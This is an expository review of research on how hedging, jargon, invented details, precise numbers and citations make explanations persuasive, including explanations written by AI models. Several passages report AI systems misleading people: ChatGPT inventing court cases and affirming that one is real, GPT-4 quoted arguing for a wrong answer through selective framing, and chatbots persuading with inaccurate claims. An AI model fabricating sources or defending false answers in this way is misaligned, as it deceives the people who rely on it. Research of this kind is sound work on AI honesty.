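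Across all groups, hedging lowered ratings of a claim's breadth (how widely it applied) by 0.30 points and of its credibility by 0.14. The past tense lowered breadth ratings by 0.36 but raised credibility ratings by 0.05, perhaps because "statins reduced" reports a result without extending it to everyone. A writer can thus use the past tense to limit a claim without making it less believable, although the gain in credibility is very small. These averages include ratings from two AI models as well as people.

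Experts were more cautious than lay people about the unqualified claims. Psychologists rated them 0.22 points less credible than lay people did, and biomedical researchers 0.24 points less. They also rated the claims as less widely applicable, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. Switching to the past tense improved credibility more for both groups of experts than for lay people. This is probably because researchers know how often a finding fails to hold beyond the people in the original study. A scientist who writes an unqualified sentence may therefore expect readers to assume limits that lay readers don't.

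All the conclusions came from published research, so the experiment doesn't show whether unqualified wording makes false claims more convincing. It also doesn't show that experts judged the claims more accurately, because the researchers had no correct ratings to compare with the experts' ratings.

Both models in the study rated the unqualified claims more credible than lay people did, ChatGPT-5 by 1.05 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.69. When asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium effect, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek usually chose the "suggests" version, as most of the human participants did.

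Peters and colleagues cite earlier work in which models summarising scientific texts replaced qualified claims with generic ones. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the broad claim was in the original text or the model removed a qualification.

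## Technical vocabulary

Specialist terms can make a sentence sound authoritative even without words such as "certainly" or "definitely". Readers who don't know the terms can't tell exactly what the sentence means, let alone whether it is true. Language models can write in the vocabulary of almost any field, so using the right terms is now weaker evidence that a writer has studied the subject.

### One false claim in two vocabularies

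Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which is false. An explanation could defend the belief in plain or technical words:

| Wording | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Plain | Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because it wears away the smooth layer that covers the ends of the bones. |
| Technical | Cracking the metacarpophalangeal joints causes arthritis, because it erodes the articular cartilage. |

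The metacarpophalangeal joints are the knuckles, and articular cartilage is the smooth layer on the ends of the bones. Both versions make the same two checkable claims, that cracking your knuckles wears away this layer and that arthritis follows. The technical version adds no measurement, source or further step, so it gives no extra reason to believe the conclusion. Most people would have to look up two terms before checking it, though a doctor could check either version equally easily.

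### How technical words might persuade

Readers may take jargon as a sign of expertise, since people who use a field's terms have often studied it. If so, jargon should raise novices' opinion of any explanation, good or bad. Experts can tell whether the writer has used the terms properly, so irrelevant jargon should either have no effect on their opinion or lower it.

Jargon may also seem to supply a deeper cause. A novice who notices that an explanation skips a step may assume that an unfamiliar term names that step. If so, jargon should make an explanation more convincing mainly when it has gaps, and it shouldn't sway experts, who know whether the term fills the gap.

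Jargon may stop people from checking an explanation. If so, novices would miss errors in technical text that they would have caught in plain text, while experts would catch them in both.

Any of these effects would have to outweigh the loss of fluency that unfamiliar words bring.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues published the best-known experiments on this subject. People read about psychology findings and rated explanations of them from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions of each explanation added that brain scans link the curse to frontal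 lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This added information doesn't explain why people guess too high rather than too low.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The students' results suggest that some training in a field isn't enough to protect people from this effect, although the student group was very small.

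Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate this result, and a related finding about brain images, had largely failed. In their own experiments, people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result suited their beliefs but criticised the same study when it didn't.

The evidence for an effect of brain images is now poor. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce it. The evidence for an effect of neuroscience text is stronger. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, but adding brain scans did not raise them further. A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 people,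 found a small but statistically significant effect of neuroscience information on lay people.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) tested how the effect changes with expertise. In its online study, 430 people rated explanations of the 18 findings from the 2008 experiments. The table shows how much irrelevant neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

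| Level of expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High-school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| Doctorate in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

Giving a real explanation instead of restating the finding also multiplied the odds by 2.0. For people whose education ended with high school, adding a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience therefore raised the odds about as much as giving an actual explanation. The model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount from each education level to the next, so the figures for the highest and lowest levels are less certain than they look.

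Väth and colleagues also used the curse-of-knowledge example in a class for biology and biochemistry students, collecting 887 ratings between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 but hardly changed the bad one's, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. The class rated only one of the 18 findings, so this isn't necessarily a failed replication. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with few examples could easily miss or exaggerate the effect.

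The effect in these experiments may not come from vocabulary, because the added sentence also made a claim about the brain and cited scans as evidence. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes further work by Weisberg and colleagues in which any reference to the brain was enough to produce the effect, with or without jargon. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found a similar preference in several other sciences for explanations that mention smaller parts or more basic processes, even irrelevant ones. Both results suggest that people are looking for a deeper cause, which a writer can also offer in ordinary words.

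### Filling the gap in a circular explanation

The most thorough test of jargon itself is by Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, who ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One of their questions was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The circular explanation was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, leading to bladder cancer. A second version added the phrase "specifically, changing base excision repair", which refers to a way that cells mend their DNA. A third used the technical term in place of some of the plain words, which kept the length about the same. Cruz and Lombrozo made the same three versions of a partial explanation and a complete one. These are the estimated average ratings on seven-point scales:

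| | Plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Satisfaction, partial | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Satisfaction, complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensibility, circular | 4.25 | 4.15 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensibility, partial | 4.82 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Comprehensibility, complete | 5.23 | 4.68 | 4.40 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it made none easier to understand. The circular explanations with jargon still scored lower than the partial ones without it, although different people rated the two kinds.

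A further experiment with 1,014 people compared two of the possible reasons. Jargon made the writer seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. An impression of expertise therefore can't account for the whole pattern. The number of gaps people reported in the explanation fit the pattern better, because jargon reduced it much more for circular explanations than for complete ones. In a statistical analysis, these gap ratings accounted for a little over half of the rise in satisfaction. This last result is correlational, so people who liked an explanation for some other reason may also have reported fewer gaps.

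"Base excision repair" is a real process, so adding the term to an explanation also adds a claim. To rule out the added claim as the cause of the effect, Cruz and Lombrozo replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". Circular explanations with the invented words were still more satisfying than those without, including in an experiment that presented them as social media posts. This is the best evidence that the vocabulary itself has an effect, because nobody could have learned anything from a word that doesn't exist.

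The evidence on whether jargon stops people from checking explanations is mixed. When participants had to write their own explanation after reading a circular one, the advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. A follow-up question that no one could answer from the circular text also reduced it. Many people evidently hadn't looked for the gap in the explanation until the task made them. Yet jargon made participants more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. They may have stopped examining the text themselves but still wanted someone else to examine it.

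People also expected to explain a phenomenon better after reading about it in jargon, but only 22% of the explanations they then wrote contained jargon. Other participants rated those explanations 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read plain text. They rated the jargon readers' other explanations, which contained no jargon, only 0.14 points higher, and that difference was not statistically significant.

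None of this shows that jargon makes people believe false claims. "Why do scented candles cause bladder cancer?" presupposes that they do, and the main results concern how satisfying the answer was. The neuroscience experiments have the same limitation, because they presented each psychological finding as a fact. Someone reading an AI explanation, however, often has to decide whether the answer is true.

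### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested people with more education. He paid 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's degrees, to judge the research described in two published abstracts. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. He added this sentence to one abstract, chosen at random: "A mathematical model (TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf) is developed to describe sequential effects." The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

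On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences and 13.9 among those with other degrees, such as education. Among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the difference was −1.3 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Eriksson also reports no effect in medicine, but only 16 participants had medical degrees, and their average difference of 3.0 points is compatible with anything from about −5 to +11.

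General experience with research did not protect people. The effect was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Knowing some mathematics may have helped people, as Eriksson suspects, but he didn't measure their mathematical knowledge, and people who choose technical degrees differ from others in many ways.

### Impressive-sounding nonsense

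*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) tested how profound people find meaningless sentences. The sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events", came from websites that arrange random buzzwords grammatically. In the first study, 279 undergraduates rated ten of them from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound.

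Students who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers gave the meaningless sentences lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33), as did those who did better on a vocabulary test (−0.37). Pennycook and colleagues suggest that some people are readier to find meaning in anything, while others fail to notice that a particular sentence has none. The first resembles a general readiness to accept explanations, and the second a poor ability to tell right explanations from wrong ones. In later studies, the links with reasoning and beliefs were weaker for ordinary sayings such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", so better reasoners were not just harder to impress in general.

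The experiment is less relevant to technical vocabulary than people sometimes assume. Most of the words were familiar, and the sentences were vague rather than specialised. The researchers told students to think about what each sentence might mean, which encouraged a charitable reading. The experiment also had no plain version for comparison, and a person can find a sentence profound without believing it.

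### When hard words backfire

Other experiments have found that jargon puts people off. We Rep STEM, a science news site, describes a study in which the communication researcher Shulman and her team had 650 adults read three paragraphs about science. Half the adults read versions with jargon. Shulman concluded that difficult words signal to readers that they don't belong, even when the text defines the terms. In an earlier paper on the same participants, her team reported that jargon made people less persuaded by the science and less supportive of the technologies described. She thinks people who struggle with a text start to argue against it.

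*The seductive allure of technical language* (Silas, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports both effects in one experiment. In December 2020, 996 British adults each saw one explanation of how vaccines and herd immunity work. In the good version, vaccines work by triggering an immune response, and in the bad one, they work because "you have the vaccine in your body". Technical versions used phrases like "pathogens such as viruses" instead of "viruses".

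Technical language raised the bad explanation's average rating from 5.36 to 5.71 out of 7 and lowered the good one's from 6.35 to 6.11. The gap shrank from 0.99 points to 0.40, so the ratings separated good explanations from bad ones less well. Technical language had no detectable direct effect on whether people said they would get vaccinated, so a better rating didn't necessarily lead to a different decision.

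Differences in how studies used jargon and what they measured explain much of the conflict. Jargon tends to help when it is added to an explanation with an obvious gap and lay readers rate how satisfying the result is. It tends to hurt when it replaces clear words in an explanation that already works, or when the study measures how well people understood. Some results still don't fit this pattern. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that adding neuroscience helped good explanations too, and Väth and colleagues found no clear difference between its effects on good and bad ones. Perhaps a reference to the brain adds prestige or a seemingly deeper cause even when nothing is missing.

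Plain wording may also have a drawback. Cruz and Lombrozo cite earlier work in which explanations without jargon made people more confident in their own understanding, while jargon made them defer more to experts. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, ask whether avoiding jargon both helps and hinders people evaluating scientific information. A false explanation in simple words could leave someone sure that they understand it and don't need to ask anyone.

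### Technical terms in AI explanations

Most of the evidence that technical vocabulary makes AI explanations more convincing comes from these human-written texts. However, de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to text from GPT-4o in *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*. They recruited online workers who believed at least one of five myths about gig work, such as that people who do the same work for the same hours get the same pay. Each of 204 workers defended a myth in writing, then read a text arguing against it.

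About 34 workers read each of six kinds of text. One was a fixed expert text that the researchers wrote from the academic literature. For two others, GPT-4o selected the arguments from the expert text that best answered the worker, with instructions to be persuasive in one and without them in the other. GPT-4o wrote another two without the expert text, again with and without those instructions. The last combined the expert text with GPT-4o's own arguments. The researchers cite Cruz and Lombrozo's finding as a reason for including field-specific terms.

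Agreement with the myth fell by an average of 23 points on a scale from −50 to 50, and 45% of the workers switched to disagreeing. The six kinds of text did not differ significantly in their effect. Compared with the researchers' own text, the estimates for the others ranged from 4.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher, each with a standard error of about 6. The experiment could therefore have missed a difference of 10 points.

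Even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of the vocabulary, because the texts with expert material also had different facts, arguments and references, and GPT-4o was free to use technical terms in the others. Some workers said that the references had increased their confidence. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so part of the 23-point fall may have come from workers reconsidering their views as they wrote. Part may also have come from how workers were chosen, since they had all just agreed with a myth and might have agreed less if asked again. Because the texts argued against false beliefs, the results concern correcting errors rather than spreading them.

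A direct test would present both true and false claims in pairs of wordings like the two about knuckles. It would also need readers who know the field, since the experiments with human-written explanations suggest that these readers may react in the opposite way from novices.

Cruz and Lombrozo suggest, but did not test, that models may learn to use jargon because their training reflects what people like in explanations. Their results suggest that such training would favour jargon mainly where it hides a gap in an explanation, because people found complete explanations no more satisfying with jargon.

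## Invented details, numbers and citations

Technical terms make a writer sound informed. Names, dates and figures go further, because they seem to report something that happened. Here are two more ways to defend the false belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis:

| Wording | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Vague | Some research has found more arthritis among people who crack their knuckles. |
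| Specific | A 1994 study of 1,312 factory workers in Leeds found arthritis in 23% of those who cracked their knuckles and 14% of the rest. |

The Leeds study doesn't exist, and its details are all fabricated. If it did exist, it would support the conclusion better than the vague version does. But the specific version is less likely to be true, because it requires one particular study with particular results, while the vague version requires only that some study found a link. A reader who finds the specific version more believable is probably taking the details as a sign that the writer has seen the evidence.

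When a person gives a study's sample size, it is usually sensible to infer that they have read the study, since otherwise they would have to make up the number and risk getting caught. But a language model can generate a sample size as easily as any other phrase, whether or not there was a study.

Specific details also look checkable, so readers may assume that someone would have noticed if they were false. That assumption is reasonable for published writing. If 1% of readers look up a figure, the chance that at least one of 500 readers does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so the chance is 1%.

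### Trivial details in testimony

The best-known experiments on irrelevant detail are about eyewitnesses. Bell published them with the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus in 1989 and describes them in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* In one, college students read a summary of a criminal case in which the prosecution's eyewitness said the defendant was the culprit and the defence's eyewitness said it was someone else. Depending on the version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi".

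The brand names had no significant effect when nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items. When that witness admitted to not remembering the items, 47% of students voted guilty after the vague defence testimony and 6% after the detailed testimony. The students also thought the detailed witness had a better memory for the culprit's face. They seem to have reasoned that someone who remembered the sweets had been paying attention.

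That reasoning may be wrong. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than others did. The persuasive effect of minor details is also unreliable. Bell and Loftus found in another experiment that details unrelated to the crime affected verdicts, but four later studies by Bell and Jones found that minor details had no significant effect on how honest a person seemed.

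People who read a chatbot's reply rarely also hear from a rival witness who admits to forgetting, so the closer comparison is the version of the experiment without such a witness, in which detail made no clear difference. The version with that witness might apply to someone who weighs a chatbot's exact account against their own hazy memory, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Precise and round numbers

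A precise number can persuade in a similar way. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In the first, people judged someone who answered "2,611 miles" more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 people guessed product prices after hearing suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes that these choices reflect how confident the advisers seemed, which is different from how much they knew.

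Still, readers have some reason to trust precise numbers. When Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed people's estimates of uncertain quantities, the more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and precision carried information that people's own confidence ratings did not. However, *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* cites work suggesting that precision adds credibility unless it seems unwarranted. A forecast of a 23.41% chance of rain might therefore impress people less than one of 20%, since nobody can forecast rain that precisely.

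Precision is a useful sign of accuracy only if people who don't know the answer tend to round. Inventing a precise number takes no knowledge. Four digits picked at random will end in two zeros only about once in a hundred tries, so even a random number usually looks precise. One false reply in *When Should I Trust This?* gave the starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol as 500 mg twice daily. The correct version used almost the same words but gave the dose as 100 mg.

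Readers can sometimes detect the error from the numbers in the explanation. One self-contradictory explanation in the experiment by Kim and colleagues claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave, 213 million out of 430 million, work out to about one half.

### Valid and random citations

A citation is a specific detail that also tells readers where to look. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust and whether they need to be relevant to do so. They expected people to trust a cited answer more because a citation looks like someone else's endorsement and lets readers check the answer. But they expected people who did check to trust it less.

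In March 2024, researchers recruited 303 people to use a question-answering website. Each person asked ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, and the site cut them to at most three sentences. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as numbers in square brackets. Hovering over a number brought up a web address.

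The citations were not the sources of the answers. For the valid ones, the site searched Google for pages relevant to the answer ChatGPT had already given. For the random ones, it used addresses that it had found for other participants' questions. These were the average ratings:

| Citations | Average trust (1–10) | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

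One citation raised trust by 0.37 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Five citations raised it by 0.44 points, which was not a significantly larger increase. The analysis treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. People who trust one answer probably tend to trust the next, so the results are less statistically certain than reported.

Ding and colleagues say in their summary that trust increased even when the citations were random, but they never directly compared all the answers with random citations to those with none. In their regression, having citations added 0.39 points to trust and having random ones subtracted 0.27, which would put random citations 0.13 points ahead of none. Combining the 0.27-point penalty with the averages in the table gives a lead of about 0.25 points. The standard error of the difference is at least 0.1, so the first estimate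 could easily be chance and the second is suggestive. The evidence that irrelevant citations raise trust less than relevant ones is stronger than the evidence that they raise it at all.

One direct comparison used only the answers whose random citations people had checked. These answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This isn't a fair test of random citations, because people who checked them may already have had doubts.

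The researchers counted hovering over a citation number to see the web address as checking, because they didn't record whether anyone opened the page. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. A quarter of the people who saw one citation per answer checked at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. Those who checked more tended to report lower trust. The researchers interpret this as sceptical people monitoring the system, but seeing a poor source could also have lowered trust. However, people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions, which is evidence against the second explanation.

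The study measured trust but did not record whether the answers were correct, so it can't show that citations made anyone believe something false. Other evidence suggests that the effect on trust is small or depends on the setting. *When Should I Trust This?* reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which source icons under a reply did not significantly change how much people trusted the chatbot or how accurate they thought the reply was.

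### Votes for answers with more citations

Much more data exists on which cited answers people prefer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes between pairs of anonymous replies from AI systems that search the web. They added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS had done with length. The weight for citations was 0.209, so between equally strong systems, a reply with one extra unit of the rescaled citation measure would win about 55% of votes.

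For about 800 conversations, the study also used a language model to judge whether each cited web page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, each corresponding to winning about 57% of votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues say that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but they stress that their analysis is purely correlational. A system that searches more widely may write better replies and also cite more pages, so people could prefer its replies without paying attention to the citations. The source also mattered to voters, who were less likely to favour replies that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that its articles can be too broad or out of date for the question.

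This need not conflict with the penalty that Ding and colleagues found for random citations, because "irrelevant" means something different in the two studies. Ding's random web addresses came from other people's questions, so a reader could see at a glance that a page about cars had nothing to do with an answer about medicine. The irrelevant pages in *Search Arena* were often on a related topic but didn't quite support the claim, which a reader could discover only by opening the page and comparing it with the reply.

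### Links that led to the right answer

Kim and colleagues showed half of Theta's answers with three links underneath, found by the AI search engine Perplexity. All the linked pages were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so they often contradicted Theta when it was wrong. The table compares answers with and without links.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answer, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
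| Agreed with wrong answer, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| d', no explanation | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| Agreed with right answer, explained | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answer, explained | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| d', explained | −0.17 | 0.10 |

When Theta gave no explanation, links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. The rise in sensitivity (d') was about three times its standard error. When Theta gave an explanation, links helped less, and the rise was only about 1.7 times its standard error. People were also slightly less likely to click a link when they had an explanation (23.6% against 28.1%, averaged over right and wrong answers), although this difference was only marginally significant.

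Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. People rejected 19.5% of wrong answers when there were no links, 24.2% when there were links but they didn't click, and 37.0% when they clicked. Because participants chose whether to click, some of this difference may come from the kind of people who do. People who clicked still accepted most of the wrong answers, perhaps because they didn't find the relevant passage or took the existence of a page on the topic as confirmation.

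The links also made answers more convincing to people who didn't open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, people rated its justification at 2.81 out of 7 without links and 3.90 with them. Their confidence in their own answers to the same questions rose from 4.92 to 5.43. Some of the confident people had read the linked pages and correctly rejected Theta's answer, but most hadn't clicked. One participant wrote, "If Theta supplied sources for its answers, I felt the answers were more credible".

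This helps reconcile the two experiments. Ding and colleagues measured trust when few people looked at the citations, so their results mostly reflect the effect of seeing that a citation was there. Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted right and wrong answers, and their links led to pages that could settle the question. Links to invented or irrelevant pages would have made the answers look just as credible without helping people check them. Kim and colleagues suggest that such links could make people rely more on wrong answers, but they didn't test this.

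In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. One question involved placing a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each following square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the mistake. These participants checked sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the large experiment, probably in part because a researcher was watching.

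Ordinary use seems closer to the lower figure. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a study in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. In the survey of 1,000 American AI users in *When Should I Trust This?*, by contrast, about 95% said they verified replies at least some of the time. The two findings are compatible, because "some of the time" could mean as little as one reply in twenty.

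### What professionals leave unchecked

Professionals who know how to look up a reference don't always do it. Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan described an example in his sanctions ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A passenger was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it replied that the decision was real and could be found in legal databases. Peter LoDuca, who signed the document, checked its flow and grammar but didn't look up the cases.

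The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. The judge fined Schwartz, his colleague and their firm $5,000. The invented decisions had names, courts, dates and page numbers, so anyone with access to a legal database could have exposed them in minutes. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT about a case, the reply came from the system that had made it up, so it was not an independent check.

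Opponents in a court case have a strong reason to check each other's references, but academic peer review has no such opponents. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference records into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who answered a question about papers suggested by AI, 13 said they cited such papers without reading them. Among 30 reviewers, 76.7% said they didn't thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample of reviewers is small and the answers are self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

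These habits may be changing. Several peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said they hadn't considered bad citations a major concern until AI-generated ones became more common. Some saw AI as a way to check references they had no time to check themselves, but weren't sure they could rely on its judgements.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

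Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied chatbots that fill a conversation with factual claims, rather than giving one detail or a few citations. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

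The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in the conversations. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies, its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

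More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. A model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of all claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to focus on facts and evidence. They estimate that a system designed for maximum persuasion would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had about one inaccurate claim.

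False claims don't necessarily persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information, persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of ones it can state correctly.

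Later experiments come closer to showing that the amount of information matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) limited some AI systems to the message length and writing speed of expert human debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the systems' effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. The limit also cut the number of words, so either change could explain the smaller effect. However, in a statistical model that included both, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion than the number of words.

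Participants in these experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with whether they thought the speaker had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly related to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

These results apply only partly to explanations. The participants were forming opinions on policy questions, which usually have no correct answer, while someone reading an explanation often wants to know whether a statement is true. The participants also had a conversation, which the 2025 experiments found to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Finally, claims can persuade because they are good reasons, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after learning several true and relevant facts.

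The experiments give no reason to think that invented facts are more convincing than true ones. But invented facts only need to be about as convincing to help a writer defend a false answer, because the writer may have few true facts to use and can always invent more.

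## True facts chosen selectively and questions quietly reworded

An explanation can lead readers to a false answer even when every reason it gives is true. It can report only the facts that favour that answer, treat rival answers less generously, or answer a slightly different question. Looking things up helps less here than it does with an invented study, which readers will find doesn't exist. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering".

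Suppose an explanation claims that a supplement works and cites two real trials that found a benefit. Suppose also that a trial finds a benefit 80% of the time if the supplement works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If these are the only two trials, two favourable results are (0.80 / 0.05)², or 256, times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. If the writer picked the best two of ten trials, that ratio is only about 12, because a useless supplement has a 9% chance of producing at least two favourable trials in ten. With the best two of forty, the ratio is about 1.7. The explanation could use the same words in all three cases, and a reader who looked up both trials would find them accurately reported.

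Omitted contrary evidence is harder to notice than a missing step in the argument, which a careful reader may be able to spot from the text alone.

### Two boys and some pebbles

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, had language models defend wrong answers. One example comes from a task in which the reader gets a premise and a second sentence. The answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the second sentence true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open.

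The premise describes two young boys in shorts and sandals on a dirt path, throwing pebbles into water. The hypothesis is only that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The right answer is clearly entailment, but the researchers told GPT-4, now an old model, to argue for "neutral".

GPT-4 began by saying that neutral was correct because the second sentence was "an accurate but not a comprehensive summary of the premise". It gave a true reason for a false verdict by answering a different question, whether the second sentence repeats everything in the premise. By that standard, almost nothing except a copy of the premise would count as entailment.

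According to the explanation's next sentence, the missing details about the boys' clothes and the dirt path "don't change the essential truth being conveyed". This is also true, but if the hypothesis conveys a truth already in the premise, the answer is entailment. A reader who remembered the original question could use the quoted statement to refute the explanation.

GPT-4 then wrote that "contradiction" was "clearly" wrong, since the second sentence didn't oppose the premise. That is correct, but few people would choose contradiction. The published excerpt contains no argument against entailment, the only serious alternative. Readers may think GPT-4 has compared the options when it has ruled out only the least plausible one.

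### Second-best answers to 500 questions

The main experiment used 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For each, the researchers chose a "second-best" answer they considered only slightly worse than the official one. They told GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 (versions now several generations old) to convince an audience that this answer was "definitely correct".

Workers on Amazon's online marketplace rated how convincing the answer was, first without the explanation and then with it. They could choose 1 (another answer is obviously better), 3 (another answer is comparable) or 5 (this answer is obviously the best). They also rated the explanation's fluency and factual correctness on the same three-step scale. The averages were:

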